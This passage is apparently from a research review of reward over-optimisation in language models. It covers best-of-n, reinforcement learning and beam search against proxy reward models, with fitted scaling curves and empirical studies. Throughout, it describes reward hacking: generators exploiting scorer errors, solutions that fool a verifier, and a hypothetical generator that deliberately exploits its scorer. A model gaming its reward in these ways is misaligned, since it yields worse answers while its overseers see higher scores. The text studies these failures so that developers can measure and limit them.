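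They then tested which case real reward models resemble. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two openly available reward models, Starling 7B and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except that the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also used an optimisation method to find token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence scored only about 1.9 points above the average, and the Llama model would almost never write it. Returning it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

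This is fairly good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but weaker evidence against rare exploits. If one answer in 100,000 were an exploit, a sample of 16,000 would contain none about 85% of the time. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they could search only a tiny part of all possible sequences. And light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

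### Errors that come with poor answers

If real errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, more search should keep improving the answers. But Gao and colleagues found that the answers got worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality.

If errors are independent of quality, a better candidate is always at least as likely as a worse one to score above any given threshold, so best-of-n never does worse on average than a single random draw, however heavy the tails of the error distribution are. For the true reward to fall below its starting level, as in the exploit example, large positive errors have to occur mainly on poor answers.

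Reward models do have errors of this kind. For example, the flattering agreement that Shapira and colleagues studied lowers an answer's quality but raises its score on many questions.

Errors can do this damage even when they are unbiased on average. In an example by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but their tails are heavier for worse answers. As selection becomes stricter, the expected quality of the selected answer falls without limit. Kwa and colleagues give an example with light-tailed errors. Answers within one standard deviation of average quality have large, unbiased, normally distributed errors, and all others have none. Almost all of the very highest scores then go to middling answers with large positive errors, rather than to excellent answers.

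Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analysed two cases without assuming that quality and error are independent. In the first, quality and error are jointly normal, and quality has the larger variance. True quality still rises without limit as selection becomes stricter, even though score and quality become uncorrelated among the top candidates. They call this outcome *benign*.

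If quality and error are jointly normal, expected quality is a straight-line function of the score, so it cannot rise and then fall as the score increases. The line can slope downwards if the errors have a larger variance than quality and are strongly negatively correlated with it, but then selection does harm from the first extra candidate.

Their second case has heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest when quality is close to its minimum of zero. Selection then drives the expected quality towards zero, which is how Majka and El-Mhamdi define the strong form. Their definition is stricter than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, which requires only a negative correlation among the top candidates. A lighter tail makes quality fall faster here, because an answer has to be worse to receive a very large error. With one version of the errors, the expected quality at a high bar m is about 1/m², and with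 a lighter-tailed version it is about 1/m³. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which answers the errors fall on, as well as the weight of the tail.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a search that used a flawed measure of user satisfaction. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose preferences drift towards what they have already seen, and the measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best version had a true satisfaction of 56,539. They designed the example to show that this can happen, and it doesn't measure how often it does.

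### Interventions and opponents

The other two effects in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy involve more than selection. *Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, and so breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher who changes test scores doesn't improve what the students know.

Gao and colleagues apply the term "causal Goodhart" to reward models that use length as a sign of quality because informative answers tend to be longer. Optimisation then produces longer answers that are no more informative. They expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart in experiments. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, however, selection alone can't cause this effect, though a mistaken idea of what causes what can make the regressional and extremal effects worse. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that the generator wrote anyway, and the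 longer ones may be more informative. Telling the generator to write longer answers, or repeatedly revising one answer to raise its score, is an intervention and can break the connection between length and informativeness.

*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another agent with different goals. The standard story is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect the reward. In search, that agent would be a generator that deliberately writes answers to exploit the scorer. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. A milder version can occur without intent if developers have trained the generator against a similar reward model, because that training has already favoured answers that benefit from the model's errors before the search begins.

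### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues ask how many times the true reward can switch between rising and falling as search increases. They replace each score with its quantile u, the share of the generator's answers that score lower. Best-of-n returns an answer at quantile u with probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹. If r(u) is the average true reward of answers at that quantile, the average true reward of best-of-n is the integral of r(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1.

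A small increase in n, the number of candidates, moves probability from answers below the e^(−1/n) quantile of scores to answers above it. This quantile is the 37th percentile for n = 1, the 90th for n = 10 and the 99th for n = 100. With 100 candidates, further search therefore helps only if the answers it makes more likely, those in the top 1% of scores, are better on average than the answers it makes less likely.

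Their Theorem 1 covers best-of-n and similar methods with one setting, under three conditions:

1. Raising the setting shifts probability towards higher scores, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one rises with the score.
2. The derivative of the logarithm of the density with respect to the setting is continuous and rises with the score. For best-of-n it is 1/n + ln u.
3. The true reward is bounded.

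According to the theorem, the average true reward then either keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction exactly once. Khalaf and colleagues use how the true reward changes at the two ends of the score range to determine which of four regimes applies.

| True reward at the lowest scores | True reward at the highest scores | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Steady improvement |
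| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking: improvement, then decline |
| Falls | Rises | "Reward grokking": decline, then improvement |
| Falls | Falls | Immediate decline |

For best-of-n, the turning point can lie below n = 1, and then only the second part of the pattern appears.

The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result. The theorem allows at most one turning point, so there may be none, and steady improvement is one of the four regimes. Hacking occurs only if the true reward falls towards the top of the score range, which depends on the scorer's errors. The true reward doesn't fall there if the errors are independent and normal with equal variance.

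The theorem needs a further condition. Suppose that, when answers are ranked by score, the bottom 50% are wrong, the next 40% are right, the next 9.9% are wrong but have polished explanations, and the top 0.1% are right, with complete and careful working. Best-of-n is then right 40% of the time for n = 1, 61% for n = 3, 5% for n = 50 and almost 100% for n = 10,000. Accuracy rises, falls and rises again, although all three conditions hold. The proof relies on a result about sign changes that applies to a fixed function, but the function it uses changes with n.

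For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the score quantile increases. This is the case in the exploit example, where expected quality rises with the score and then drops at the very top. El-Mhamdi and Hoang may have found another exception. In their calculations with log-normal errors, true quality rises, falls and rises again, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. The second rise could not last, because log-normal errors are heavy-tailed and, by Kwa and colleagues' result, true quality must eventually return to its average without selection.

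Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward decline. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised proxy rewards to varying degrees in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. They created each proxy by mixing the true reward with a random alternative. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That percentage depends on how they sampled the proxies and doesn't carry over to language models.

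Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that strong Goodhart effects are plausibly the default for general-purpose AI systems under strong optimisation, because errors are harmless only under narrow conditions. They add that nobody can predict where these effects will begin. The first claim is uncertain because it relies on mathematical examples, and there is little evidence about which errors real systems make. The second holds if developers have only the reward model's scores. Developers who also have a sample of true rewards can estimate where the true reward peaks, as Khalaf and colleagues do with HedgeTune. But a sample that contains no exploits can't show where exploits will start to get the highest scores.

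## Measuring over-optimisation with a stand-in for the truth

To find where more search starts to make answers worse, researchers have to measure the true reward at many levels of search. Having people do this is expensive. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid $242 each time crowdworkers compared one model's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's. People also disagree, so detecting small differences takes many labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), researchers on the same team preferred the same summary only 73% of the time.

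Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model, which they called the *gold* reward model, in place of people. They defined its score as the true reward, so they could measure the true reward of as many answers as they liked.

### A large model in place of people

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow written instructions. The experiment had five steps:

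1. The generator writes two answers to the same instruction.
2. The gold model scores both, and the answer with the higher score gets the label "preferred".
3. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these labels as it would from people's.
4. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning maximises the proxy's score.
5. The gold model scores the resulting answers.

Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons this way, set aside 10% for testing, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The generator had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. They shifted the scores so that the generator's unselected answers averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

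One of the instructions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows what best-of-n returned with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| n | Answer returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
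| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search had selected the right answer after ten candidates but later replaced it with a wrong one. The gold score jumps up and down because this example covers a single question. It rises and then falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions.

### How far best-of-n moves the output

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the KL divergence. For best-of-n, a formula gives this divergence without any measurement. As the previous section explained, best-of-n returns an answer at score quantile u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, whereas a single draw has density 1. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the two gives

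KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because the average of ln u over the selected answers is −1/n. The result is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. Beyond small n, multiplying the number of candidates by ten adds only about 2.3 nats.

The formula assumes that no two candidates are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that in general it gives only an upper limit. If a generator has two possible answers and gives each half the time, the divergence of best-of-n cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

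The formula is close for long answers, which rarely repeat word for word. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely answer. At n = 1,000, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no answer has a probability above one in 20 million. A short answer such as "A sponge" probably exceeds that, so the formula may overstate how far best-of-n moves the output on questions with short answers.

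### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, because the divergence behaves like a squared distance. With R as the average gain in gold score, these two curves fitted best:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β come from fitting the data and differ between proxies and between the two methods. For best-of-n, α is the rate at which answers improve at the start of the search, and β determines how fast that rate falls.

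The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. By the formula for the KL divergence, this corresponds to about 1,400 candidates. The gain at the peak is 1.25. The next table compares this case with one in which β is twice as large.

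| n | d | Gain if β = 0.2 | Gain if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

The best number of candidates is very sensitive to β. With β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1,400 candidates, but the curve is very flat near the top. Ten candidates achieve 72% of the maximum gain and 60,000 still achieve 93%, so searching too much mainly wastes computation. With β = 0.4, the gain peaks at about 12 candidates, and a thousand are hardly better than one.

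By the same calculation, the curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It is infinitely steep at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold for very small amounts of training. They also tried curves without this flaw, but those either made worse predictions at larger divergences or needed an extra coefficient.

A curve chosen to fit existing data may fail on new data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve when they had results only up to n = 1,000, and then ran the search up to n = 60,000. The gold scores followed the prediction well. This is much better evidence than a close fit to existing data, although increasing n sixtyfold raises d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

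They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. The scores grow roughly linearly with d, but a straight line doesn't predict them accurately enough. This is unfortunate for developers, because the proxy score is the one they can observe.

### Proxy size, data and generator size

Larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted all proxy sizes, and only β changed, falling as the proxy grew. They interpret this as larger proxies being more robust to answers unlike their training data.

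More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 on the test comparisons. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the average loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it only to 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues caution that the threshold may be peculiar to their setup. It was about the same for large and small proxies, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

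They also had weak evidence that two proxies with the same test loss are equally robust to search, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data. If so, developers could compare proxies without running a search. But a rare exploit of the kind described in the previous section would hardly change the test loss.

The size of the generator mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter generator started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from the search. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, even though a more capable generator might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. This result is preliminary because it rests on only two generators.

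### Search and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and its true reward also peaks at a higher KL divergence. OpenAI reported that on tasks such as summarisation, it could typically train to a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true reward declined. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates per question to reach that divergence.

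Best-of-n always chooses among the original generator's answers, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model the previous update produced, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates.

Some of this movement may have nothing to do with quality. Suppose a generator opens one answer in a thousand with a certain greeting, and training makes it do so every time. This change alone adds 6.9 nats, as much as best-of-n with about 2,700 candidates, even if the greeting doesn't affect either reward model's scores. Conversely, a small change in the right place can greatly alter a model's behaviour while adding little divergence. The same number of nats can therefore reflect different amounts of optimisation.

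The proxy score is a better common scale, because both methods maximise it. The two methods' gold scores look much more alike when plotted against it. Reinforcement learning shows a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but then peaks at a higher gold score. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that people rated summaries from the two methods about equally when best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average proxy reward, although the model trained with reinforcement learning had moved further from its starting point.

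A KL penalty during training did not improve this trade-off. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

It is less certain that the two methods need different formulas. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested the reinforcement learning curve on methods that train a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements of Reddit summaries in place of a gold score. Quality again rose and then fell, and the curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well.

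### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied this question with a theorem and a larger experiment in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026).

The theorem assumes a large pool of possible answers whose true rewards are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. Each answer in the pool suits a given question with probability p. The training data consist of M comparisons between answers, and whoever picked the pairs knew nothing about the rewards. A system uses the comparisons to choose suitable answers, and its KL divergence from a generator that ignores the rewards is at most K. Its average gain is then at most

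σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The minimum appears because two separate limits apply.

The limit from K uses a standard inequality. If one distribution is within K nats of another, then for any positive t, the average of t × reward under the first is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^(t × reward) under the second. For normal rewards measured from their mean, this logarithm is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

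gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M follows from counting the answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the question. The data contain no information about other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Even a system that knew the exact rewards of the compared answers could do no better than return the best suitable one. The highest of N normal rewards is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, and a slightly more careful version of this argument gives a limit of σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

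Aouad and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to the limit. It ranks about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair. For each question, it then draws about e^K suitable answers from this ranking and returns the best, much as best-of-n would. Ranking only √(2M) answers halves the logarithm, so when K and the data are large, the gain falls short of the limit by a factor of at most about √2.

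A search should therefore go further when its reward model has more data, but K only needs to grow with the logarithm of M. The theorem limits the gain but does not predict a decline. In the construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the reward given the comparisons, and optimising harder against such an estimate never lowers the average true reward. The gold score can fall only if the proxy is a worse estimate than the data allow.

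The group used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The generator produced 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The group trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 other prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

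These peaks followed a straight line in √(ln M), as the theorem suggests, so adding data helps very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) only from 2.53 to 3.55. For another rise of the same size, M would have to reach about 1.2 billion.

The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, √(ln M) and plain ln M fitted the peaks almost equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation. When the group made the labels noisy, ln M fitted that proxy slightly better. With exact labels, √(ln M) fitted the two larger proxies significantly better. If the gain grew with ln M, the next equal step would take 150 million comparisons instead of the 1.2 billion predicted by √(ln M). The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which explained only 57% and 80% of the variation for the smallest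 proxy.

The pattern also held when the noise reversed about a third of the labels, though the fit was a little looser. It held again when the group replaced best-of-n with *exponential tilting*, which gives each answer a weight that grows exponentially with its score. Tilting imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning without training the generator. The gold scores for individual prompts were not exactly normal, so the law seems to hold even when the theorem's assumptions are not exactly met.

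The effect of the number of comparisons is hard to isolate because the numbers of prompts and training updates also changed between runs. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons and each update used 600, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and allowed one update, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts and allowed 500 updates. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated data suggests that extra updates alone explain little, but the variety of prompts may account for much of the gain. The close fit also makes a threshold near 2,000 comparisons unlikely, since some of the proxies were trained on fewer. The newer proxies may have started with more knowledge than Gao and colleagues' models.

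### Where the stand-in can mislead

A gold model's scores can differ from human judgement, as the riddle shows. The gold model gave the pothole answer 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", 0.48, so by its measure the search found an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They give the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

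The gold model and the proxy may also make the same mistakes. If both overrate confident prose, a search that finds more of it raises both scores, and the result looks like an improvement. These shared errors make over-optimisation look milder, or seem to start later, than it would with human judges. The risk is higher when the models are closely related. All of Gao and colleagues' models had the GPT-3 architecture, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. Aouad and colleagues reduced the risk by using a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family, though models from different developers can still share biases.

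*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows how much may depend on the choice of stand-in. Its authors trained models to write stories, using reward models that compare two stories. They trained the gold model, their stand-in for the truth, on votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with those votes 79% of the time. Some proxies reasoned in writing before each verdict and others answered directly. The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight settings the gold model's peak rating was higher for the writing model trained with the direct proxy.

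This could mean that direct verdicts provide a better training signal, or the gold model may have shared the direct proxies' biases, since it also answered directly and came from the same Qwen3 family. When Raychev and colleagues asked another model to compare the two kinds of writer, it chose the one trained with direct verdicts in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories a writer produced at its highest gold rating began with the same line, which a human reader would probably have marked down.

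A search or training run can also over-optimise against the gold model itself. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) checks for this by having GPT-4 judge the same answers, and counts a model as "hacked" if its gold score rises while GPT-4's rating falls. This catches the gold model's errors only when GPT-4 doesn't share them.

### Checks against human judgement

According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all earlier studies of over-optimisation used synthetic setups because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Experiments that did use human evaluators also found over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with different limits on how far each could move from its starting point, and had people compare the results with summaries written by the posts' authors. The summaries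 improved with light optimisation but got worse with more, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

They also tested best-of-n with up to 2,048 candidates, using human judges to assess the selected summaries. They selected candidates with reward models and with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked with fewer candidates under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a better proxy raises the peak.

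Dubois and colleagues compared human and simulated judges directly. They trained reward models and measured the resulting answers with three sources of preferences:

- Crowdworkers.
- A pool of 13 simulated judges, built from several language models and prompts, with a quarter of the training labels flipped at random.
- GPT-4 with a single prompt.

With the crowdworkers and with the noisy pool, answers improved and then got worse as optimisation increased, both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. With GPT-4 alone, they did not get worse. Using GPT-4 alone also made best-of-1024 look much better than reinforcement learning, whereas people preferred reinforcement learning. People chose the reinforcement learning answers over the reference model's 55.1% of the time, compared with 50.7% for best-of-1024 and 44.3% for the model before either method was applied.

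GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, so it would have passed a standard accuracy test as a stand-in. But its labels were more consistent. A single human label differed from the majority of three other human labels 35% of the time, and the same comparison among GPT-4 labels gave only 10%. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which a search can exploit more easily.

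Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell even though their gold labels were perfectly consistent, so over-optimisation does not require noisy labels. Their proxies were smaller than the gold model, some by a factor of hundreds or more, and that difference in size would be enough to cause errors. With real, noisy labels, true quality might peak earlier than their curves predict for a proxy of the same size. Neither Dubois and colleagues nor Stiennon and colleagues fitted these curves to human judgements, so their results confirm the rise and fall but not the coefficients or the number of candidates at which the decline begins.

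## Where more search made answers worse

When problems have known answers, a program can check each returned answer, so researchers can measure over-optimisation without a gold model or human judges. The results are more mixed than those from simulated preferences. Accuracy fell with more search in some experiments but levelled off or kept rising in others, and some of the reported declines are less certain than they look.

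### A decline after 400 candidates

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported a large gain from a learned scorer and the point at which that gain began to shrink. They trained a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 as a generator on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a second model of the same size learned to predict which ones had reached the right answer.

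With 100 candidates per test problem, the two small models together solved slightly more problems than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Adding the scorer therefore helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. Accuracy improved up to 400 candidates and then started to fall, which the group attributes to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". A larger sample contains more unusual solutions, including some that the scorer badly overrates, even though the generator was not trained to fool it.

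Cobbe and colleagues inferred that the scorer probably relied on rough signs of correctness, because a large generator with a small scorer did much better than a small generator with a large scorer. They found that taking a vote among several top-ranked candidates worked better than returning only the highest-ranked one. The vote worked best among the top three to five of 100 candidates, and among about the top 30 of 3,200.

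The decline isn't limited to models from 2021, since *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for best-of-n on GSM8K.

### Padded solutions in beam search

In Snell and colleagues' experiments, beam search beat best-of-n at small budgets but lost its lead at large ones. The generator was Google's PaLM 2-S*, and the scorer was a process reward model trained on completions. They first trained the scorer on the human labels in PRM800K, but even best-of-n could easily exploit that version, probably because GPT-4 rather than PaLM 2-S* had written the dataset's solutions.

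They sorted 500 MATH problems into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the generator solved each one in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, the accuracy of beam search fell as the budget grew from 4 to 256 candidates, but the accuracy of best-of-n did not. On the third and fourth levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-n. They explain the decline on easy problems by suggesting that the scorer already rates most easy solutions correctly, so optimising further mainly amplifies its response to irrelevant features. On harder problems, the generator rarely finds a right solution unaided, so the benefits of guidance outweigh its drawbacks.

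Beam search found some solutions that were only one or two steps long and others that ended in repetitive filler. One problem is to find how many "daps" equal 42 "baps", given exchange rates between made-up units. The solution reaches the right answer, 40, with a score of 0.92. It then adds "And we're done!" (0.91) and "And that is our final answer" (0.90), and repeats both remarks later with similar scores.

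This reward model estimates the chance that a solution will end in the right answer, and an empty remark leaves that chance unchanged. Adding filler to a high-scoring partial solution can therefore preserve its score, while a step of real work in another candidate may lower that candidate's score. The filler did no harm here because the answer was right, but it could also preserve the score of an overrated solution with a wrong answer.

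The scorer also underrated correct solutions. In a geometry problem, a correct derivation scored between 0.01 and 0.03 for five steps in a row and only 0.39 at the end. The search kept it because the competing solutions scored no better.

Choosing the search method and its settings by each problem's difficulty nearly matched best-of-n with 16 candidates instead of 64. This comparison doesn't count the 2,048 attempts per problem used to estimate difficulty.

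### Falling behind plain sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with independently sampling the same number of complete solutions. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to generate solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH. Two kinds of scorer guided the search: process reward models trained on the Math-Shepherd data, and *outcome value models*, which learn from final answers to predict whether a partial solution will succeed. The paper measured pass@n rather than how often a system would return the right answer.

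Beam search was far ahead when each method produced one solution, but it gained less from each additional solution. The table gives approximate results for both generators.

| Problems and scorer | Lead of beam search with 1 solution | When plain sampling is ahead | Gap with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, process reward model | Over 20 points | By 16 solutions | 5 points behind |
| MATH, outcome value model | Ahead | From 4 solutions | 20 points behind |

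With the process reward model on MATH, the gap at 32 solutions was nearly 30 points. The comparison favoured beam search because it generated eight versions of each step for every partial solution it kept, so finishing 32 solutions took roughly as much text as 256 independent attempts.

In these tests, pass@n kept rising for both methods, but more slowly for beam search. In another test, Yu and colleagues always kept eight partial solutions but chose them from a growing number of candidates. Adding candidates did not raise pass@n and sometimes lowered it.

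In 77% to 89% of the problems that beam search with the outcome value model failed to solve, the search had found a partial solution that could still have led to the right answer, but it dropped all such solutions. A partial solution counted as viable if any of 4 completions (for GSM8K) or 16 completions (for MATH) reached the right answer. Because one success was enough, some of the dropped solutions were weak, and even a perfect estimate of their value might have ranked them low.

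The shortfall was larger on hard problems. For DeepSeekMath with the outcome value model, beam search with 32 solutions was 3.1 points behind plain sampling on the easiest level of MATH and 23.9 points behind on the hardest. When the hardest level was left out of the training data, the gap on that level grew to 32.8 points.

This seems to contradict Snell and colleagues, who found that beam search helped on fairly hard problems and hurt on easy ones. The difference probably comes from what the two groups measured. On a hard problem, independent attempts cover many approaches and are more likely to include a correct solution, which raises pass@n. But a learned scorer or a vote may not select that solution, so the returned answer benefits less. Yu and colleagues' results apply directly to tasks with an exact check, such as formal proofs, but they don't show that beam search returns worse answers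 on other tasks.

As a remedy, Yu and colleagues tried choosing partial solutions at random, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring ones. For DeepSeekMath on MATH, this raised the share of selection steps that kept at least one viable partial solution by up to 6.1 percentage points. The largest gain came from the most random setting, in which a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 10% more likely to be chosen than one with a score of 0. Randomness may help because the highest-scoring partial solutions are often similar and fail together. The group tested this method only on single selection steps, not in complete searches.

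### Easy questions and rare wrong answers

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that reward models do worse in search when questions are easy, when there are many candidates and when the candidates vary widely. They mainly used Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B to generate candidates, and an outcome reward model and a process reward model from the developer Skywork to score them. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on 500 MATH problems with 128 candidates each. Level 1 contains the questions that the generator answered correctly at least nine times out of ten.

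| Difficulty | Questions | Majority voting | Best-of-128, outcome reward model | Best-of-128, process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4% | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2% | 58.5% | 53.8% |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3% | 17.3% | 21.8% |
| All | 500 | 65.4% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

Part of the pattern follows from the definition of difficulty, because if the generator is usually right on a question, a vote is almost certain to be right too. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the dataset's own difficulty levels. On the easiest level, voting reached 93% and the process reward model 79%, while on the hardest, the process reward model reached 46% and voting 37%.

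The 88.3% on level 1 is the clearest sign of harm. A single attempt at these questions is right at least about 90% of the time, so picking the solution the process reward model scored highest out of 128 was probably slightly worse than picking one at random.

The evidence that more candidates reduce overall accuracy is weaker. In one test with the outcome reward model, best-of-n scored 64% with 16 candidates, 67% with 32, 66% with 64 and 63% with 128. But the table above gives 67.8% for the same generator, reward model and number of candidates. Repeated runs of best-of-n with the process reward model also ranged from 61% to 70%, so a drop of four points is well within that variation. Elsewhere the group describes accuracy as levelling off at about 30 candidates, which fits the numbers better.

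They also looked at the highest-scoring wrong solution for each question. Its final answer usually appeared fewer than five times among the candidates, while common wrong answers seldom got the highest score. The group suggests that reward models score such unusual solutions inaccurately because few of them appear in the training data. This may be true, but if a generator's mistakes are scattered over many different answers, the top-scoring mistake will usually be a rare one whichever scorer is used.

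Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the generator's output more varied, consistently lowered best-of-n accuracy. Voting and pass@n stayed stable except at the highest temperatures. The candidates were therefore about as likely to include a correct answer, but the reward model selected it less often.

Li and colleagues designed their remedy, CRISP, around these three conditions:

1. Generate 16 complete solutions and group them by final answer.
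2. If they all agree, return that answer without using the reward model.
3. Otherwise, add up the scores within each group, as in weighted voting.
4. Take the best solution from each leading group, keep its opening steps and have the generator complete them in new ways.
5. Add the new solutions to the groups and repeat for a few rounds, then return the best solution from the leading group.

CRISP averaged 76.8% over five runs on MATH with Qwen2.5-3B and the process reward model, compared with 71.4% for Monte Carlo tree search, 69.8% for beam search and 65.2% for best-of-n. CRISP generated about as many tokens as best-of-n and less than half as many as beam search.

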